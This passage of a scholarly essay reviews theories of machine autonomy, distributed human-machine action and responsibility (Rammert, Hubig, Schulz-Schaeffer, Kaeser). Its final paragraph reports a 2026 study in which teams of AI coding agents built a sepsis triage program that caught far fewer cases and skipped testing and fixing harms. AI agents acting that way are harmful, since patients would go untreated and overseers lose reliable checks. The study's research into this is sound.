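Kaeser reached a similar view independently. He thinks that granting a device "subjectivity" mainly describes a new way people deal with it, and he calls a built-in "machine self" an unfulfillable dream of roboticists. He observes that we naturally play against a chess computer, not a heap of circuits, just as we play against a person, not their neurons. The comparison could also help his opponents. A person really is more than the neurons we ignore, so we can't tell whether something is more than its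 parts from how we treat it.

Shala's own position has a related difficulty. She writes that people invented both their own autonomy and that of machines. If people ascribe autonomy in both cases, she needs a further reason to treat only the machine's as derivative. Her reason is that people set the purposes, and she sees no need to build machines that could escape them. She cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought self-conscious robots were possible but doubted anyone would ever make one, because there would be no point. That predicts what people will want to build but leaves open what such a robot would be if someone built one.

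Someone who follows Dörner could reply that a creature can have needs of its own even if others set its purpose. Shala herself supports this reply when she reports that the cognitive scientist Alexander Riegler likens the relation between people and autonomous machines to the domestication of animals. Breeders developed sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog's hunger is its own and does not depend on people saying it is hungry.

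The same reply works against ascription. If everyone left the hospital and forgot about the robot, its charge would still fall, its motives would still compete, and it would still go looking for a charger. How the robot works doesn't depend on what people call it. Shala can answer that people decide whether working this way should be called "autonomy". But she already concedes part of the reply in her second condition, which requires the robot to meet the criteria before the ascription is correct.

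## Action shared among people, machines and programs

The discussion so far has attributed autonomy to either the robot or its builder. In "Technik in Aktion", Rammert wants to describe what people, machines and programs do together. He complains that the theories of technology available to sociologists were badly suited to this, because both of the main kinds separated technology from society.

The older kind of research studies the effects of technology, such as whether it relieves people of work or alienates them, and treats a machine as a fixed factor that acts on society from outside. The younger kind studies how economic interests, political power and cultural models shape a technology while people are still developing it. In the case of the hospital's transport robot, the older kind would examine what happens to the nurses' jobs, and the younger kind why the hospital and the manufacturer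 wanted such a robot. Neither would pay much attention to what happens when a bed blocks the corridor and the robot looks for a way round while a nurse decides whether to move the bed. Rammert objects that the older kind accepts autonomous machines as facts, and that the younger kind focuses so much on how people construct machines that it overlooks what the machines contribute and how they resist people's plans.

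He thinks this separation persists because of two illusions. People overestimate their own freedom of action, and they imagine technical objects as perfectly determined. He sees the second illusion in the illustrations of machine books since the seventeenth century. The machines' operators disappeared from the pictures first, and later even their hands and eyes disappeared.

### From the hand drill to the team

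Rammert begins by comparing machines only with other machines. A technical system can do four kinds of things for itself: move, work, sense and control its own course. Most modern systems combine all four, so he ranks their overall performance on a five-level scale. He illustrates the first four levels with ways of drilling a hole.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Nothing by itself; a person moves it | Hand drill |
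| Active | Carries out some operations by itself | Power drill that turns at the press of a button |
| Reactive | Adapts to its surroundings in a simple way | Drill that senses harder concrete and switches to hammer action |
| Interactive | Coordinates its parts, or several agents, to solve a task | Tunnelling system that finds its own path through rock |
| Transactive | Reflects on how its own actions, those of others and the joint action affect one another, and changes ends and means accordingly | Only human teams, as of 2003 |

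The step from the third level to the fourth matters most to Rammert. The drill that meets concrete has one response to one kind of resistance, and the ordinary language of cause and effect describes it adequately. In the tunnelling system, a sensor reading may lead the computer to steer left, which changes what the drill head meets and what the sensors measure next. Rammert thinks it makes sense to speak of agents and interaction once the parts can behave differently towards one another and change their behaviour in response to past experience. A bell-pull and its bell cannot do this, but football robots that pass the ball back and forth instead of charging at the goal can, as can the programs in a large multi-agent system, where an agent may stop cooperating with another after bad experiences with it.

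The scale is useful because an engineer can place a machine on it by observing what the machine does, without first settling whether it has free will. But the scale does little to show who sets the goal. The tunnelling system looks for the best path only within a corridor that its programmers have laid down, and, like the hand drill, it does not determine where the tunnel should end. The scale also combines coordinating with others and changing one's goals, although a machine can do one without the other. A robot built on Dörner's plan switches between its goals without having to coordinate with anyone, so its level on the scale is hard to determine.

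### What changes for the user

The relation between people and machines changes as machines become more active, and Rammert distinguishes three forms of it. In a purely instrumental relation, a person uses a thing, such as a paper diary. In an "instructive-communicative" relation, the person gives a programmable machine instructions at an interface, for example by typing a meeting into an electronic calendar. In an "interactive-communicative" relation, the system helps to work out what the user wants and decides for itself how to do it. A scheduling program might prompt the user to enter how urgent the meeting is and then suggest Thursday, because this user has turned down most Friday meetings.

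In the third relation, the other side must be able to depart from what the user expects, so an exchange of sentences is not enough. Rammert regards Weizenbaum's ELIZA as an instrument because he thinks it gave only standardised answers. He calls the two-way relation "interactivity" to distinguish it from interaction between people, and points out that the system's developers remain in the background even if the user feels that the program is a partner.

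The philosopher Christoph Hubig considers even the looser sense of "interaction" too generous. In his chapter in *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić 2019), he describes how people who interact form expectations about each other's expectations and correct them by talking. A program tracks what its user does and builds a stereotype from it, and the user cannot see how. Hubig therefore prefers "co-action". His point about talking is out of date, because users can now tell a program based on a language model that the Friday course has ended and Fridays are free again. His point about transparency still holds, because users still cannot see how the program arrives at its suggestions.

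### Who acts when an aircraft flies?

Rammert thinks the usual answer, that the pilot acts and the aircraft functions, is now wrong, though it may have been true for a short time in the pioneering days of aviation. He shows why by adding the missing participants step by step.

Rammert starts with other people. The co-pilot enters coordinates into the navigation computer, the airline has chosen the route, and controllers on the ground tell the crew to correct their altitude. He then adds the people who earlier laid down the airways, wrote the navigation programs, trained the crew and serviced the aircraft. Here he borrows the sociologist Steve Fuller's idea that an action always starts in the middle of other actions. Fuller's evidence was patent law, which gives inventors a right for only a limited time. Fuller thought this was fair because earlier generations had contributed to every invention.

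Rammert finally adds the technology. The autopilot, a program, flies the aircraft for long stretches, and automatic systems for landing, navigation and keeping a safe distance help to determine its height, direction and manoeuvres. He concludes that flying is distributed action (*verteiltes Handeln*), shared among people, machines and programs in a socio-technical constellation. Each has a degree of agency that varies with the situation. The autopilot's share, for instance, is large during a quiet cruise and shrinks when the crew takes over to avoid a storm. He therefore argues that autonomy is spread over the activities of the whole constellation and doesn't belong to the people or the technology alone.

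He counts a cash payout as part of a social action whether a bank clerk or a machine makes it, but he does not claim that machines act as people do. This is hard to dispute. The conclusion about autonomy goes further, and it holds only for technical autonomy. Autonomy in Kant's sense stays with people, however widely the work is shared. A pilot, for example, can refuse to take off because she thinks the flight would be irresponsible, and the autopilot takes over none of that ability when it takes over the steering.

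Before Rammert, the engineer and philosopher Günter Ropohl had already put people and machines into one system. His formal model of 1979 combines human and technical subsystems into a single unit of action. Rammert objects that Ropohl adds the subsystems together instead of studying how they interact, and that he concentrates on which human functions a machine replaces. Rammert argues that this approach misses delegation, as when a pilot hands the steering to the autopilot, monitors it and takes the steering back.

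The French sociologist Bruno Latour went further than Ropohl and described networks of human and non-human "actants". An actant is anything that can correctly be the subject of a sentence, so the pilot who lands the aircraft and the fog that closes the airport are both actants. Rammert finds this original and useful for case studies. But the definition groups a pilot, an autopilot and fog together, although what they do is obviously different. Rammert's own scale is meant to preserve these differences. He also criticizes Latour for focusing on who belongs to a network and neglecting the interactions that create and change it.

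### Loose coupling instead of a chain of command

Engineers usually divide a task into functions and connect the results in a fixed order. Rammert calls this hierarchical division and thinks the new machines make another pattern possible, "fragmental" distribution. The units work in parallel and often separately, but with reference to the whole. They are loosely linked and organise themselves within a fixed frame, and the situation determines whether a person, a machine or a program does a particular job.

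Suppose a hospital has three transport robots and twelve deliveries. Under hierarchical division, a central computer gives each robot four. If one gets stuck behind a bed, its deliveries wait until the computer changes the plan. Under fragmental distribution, the robots negotiate. The nearest free robot takes over a delivery from the stuck one, and a nurse carries the most urgent one herself. Fragmental distribution handles surprises better but makes it harder to predict who will deliver what. Rammert admits that it strengthens people's fear of technology out of control, which he attributes to old ideas of what technology and action are.

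Rammert's evidence comes partly from computer science and partly from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on an American warship after its navigation system had failed. The crew worked out a new way to find their position by trying out routines, letting them overlap and gradually improving them. Rammert takes this to show that distributed activities need neither a plan nor hierarchical integration. The case does show that people can improvise without a plan, but the sailors were still under a captain's command, and whether machines can improvise in the same way remains open. Rammert's main example of distributed action, an airliner, also has a captain with the final say, so it is only a partial example of fragmental distribution. Multi-agent systems fit the description better.

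Sociologists and computer scientists studied such systems together in socionics (*Sozionik*). Socionics takes societies as models for technology, much as bionics takes living things. Its researchers tried markets, auctions and scientific communities as models for how programs might share work. Rammert expected more from this than from letting robots or algorithms compete until the best survive, because societies have already tested many ways of coordinating independent members. He thought sociology would benefit too, since the collaboration forces it to define its concepts more clearly.

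Rammert therefore advises designers to ask which distribution of activities suits a particular task and how much autonomy each participant needs for it, rather than how much autonomy machines may have in general. Engineers tend to automate until people have no chance to make mistakes, while critics of technology want to give people as many chances to intervene as possible. Rammert considers both habits blind. Against the critics, he asks readers to imagine an emergency landing brake in an aircraft. He does not explain the example, but a train can usually stop safely where it is when a passenger pulls the emergency brake, whereas an aircraft cannot, so the brake would let one frightened passenger endanger everyone.

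The example shows that more human control is not always safer, but not how much control the crew should have. Rammert's recommendation to balance performance and risk is too general to settle that. He is more specific about what to compare. He thinks designers learn little from comparing people with machines and more from comparing whole constellations, such as people using books and tables of contents with people using computers and databases.

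### Who is responsible?

If people and machines, from the route planner to the autopilot, all contribute to a flight, it may be hard to say who is responsible for a crash. Rammert says little about this, and his two remarks, though true, would not help an investigator decide. He calls it banal that an autopilot bears no legal responsibility, and adds that pilots and air traffic controllers do not always have as much autonomy and responsibility in practice as they are capable of.

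Kaeser takes the problem more seriously. He connects Rammert's idea of distributed action with his own pupils, who wanted him to divide the blame for late work between them and their crashed computers. He then supposes that an air traffic control system fails although no individual has made an obvious mistake. Responsibility might lie with the software developers, the heads of the computing centres, the airline's executives, the politicians who approved the system, or nobody in particular. Kaeser finds it hard to locate responsibility in the traditional sense at all in large technical systems.

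The pupils' case is easier than he makes it look. He used to tell them that anyone who works on a computer should keep a copy on a disk, so they could have avoided losing their work even though they could not have prevented the crash. The computer helped cause the delay, but the pupils were still to blame for it, so helping to cause an event does not automatically mean sharing the blame. It matters more who could have foreseen the problem and done something about it. In air traffic control, that may be several people, each for a different part of the failure.

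In Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić's collection, Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, who had worked with Rammert on these questions, distinguishes three sides of an action. The effective side is bringing about a change, the regulative side is guiding the action according to a plan, and the intentional side is setting the goal. He divides the regulative side into steering, which keeps the action to the plan, and control, which is the ability to see when the action departs from the plan and to intervene.

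A coffee machine takes over pouring the water and steering that process, but its owner keeps control because she knows how to make coffee and notices when something goes wrong. A banknote counter counts a thousand notes a minute, which nobody can check while it is running, so the cashier can test it beforehand but then has to trust it. Schulz-Schaeffer then discusses navigation devices, which also take over planning and may take account of a traffic jam that the driver has not heard about. Planning can also affect the goal. A traveller who wants above all to be on time may get the fastest train connection from a route planner and discover on the way that it involves a risky change.

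Schulz-Schaeffer analyses action rather than liability, but his distinction suggests a rule for assigning responsibility. When an autopilot steers, the pilots are responsible for watching it as long as they can recognise an error and correct it in time. If its designers have made this impossible, control has passed to those who designed, tested and approved the system, and much of the responsibility should pass to them too. Kaeser cites a field study that shows why this matters in practice. In it, the sociologist Victor Scardigli found that the engineers who automate aircraft believe they now have the flying experience themselves and regard the pilots as their delegates on board.

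The principle behind such a rule, according to Hubig, is that people can delegate tasks to a machine but remain responsible for having delegated them. He distinguishes three kinds of autonomy to show what people can delegate. A system with operative autonomy chooses the means to a given purpose, such as the route to a destination. One with strategic autonomy also chooses purposes under given goals, for example when it runs a factory and decides which order to fill first. Moral autonomy is the freedom to accept or reject the principles themselves, and nobody can delegate that. In his view, a machine can report that it lacks the information for a task, but not that it declined to acquire it because it rejected the principle behind the task. Language models now refuse harmful requests and give reasons, which looks like a counterexample, but Hubig could answer that their developers trained them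 to do so and that the refusal only simulates moral autonomy.

He agrees with Latour that it is often impossible to attribute each effect in a network to people, technology or nature. He therefore wants openness about how developers train such systems, and he considers legal shortcuts. The European Parliament proposed one in 2017, an "electronic person" that victims could sue and that would pay them from a fund. Another is to extend the strict liability that already applies to the keepers of cars, who have to pay for damage even if they did nothing wrong. Under either, victims would not first have to work out what each part of the network contributed to the harm. Strict liability seems better because it leaves a person or company with a reason to prevent the next accident, whereas contributors to a shared fund might feel that they had already paid for it.

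Artificial agents now also form teams of the kind that Rammert thought only people could form, though they do not yet reliably reach his fifth level. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one manager agent and eight coding agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, because catching that many cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients for $4,000 each and discharging the rest for $500 each, an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to weigh one requirement against the other, and teams did so less safely than a single agent. With the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was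 about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it, and these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap across the models. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, although it explained less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles. Having a manager did not prevent it, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and empowered to change any part of it.
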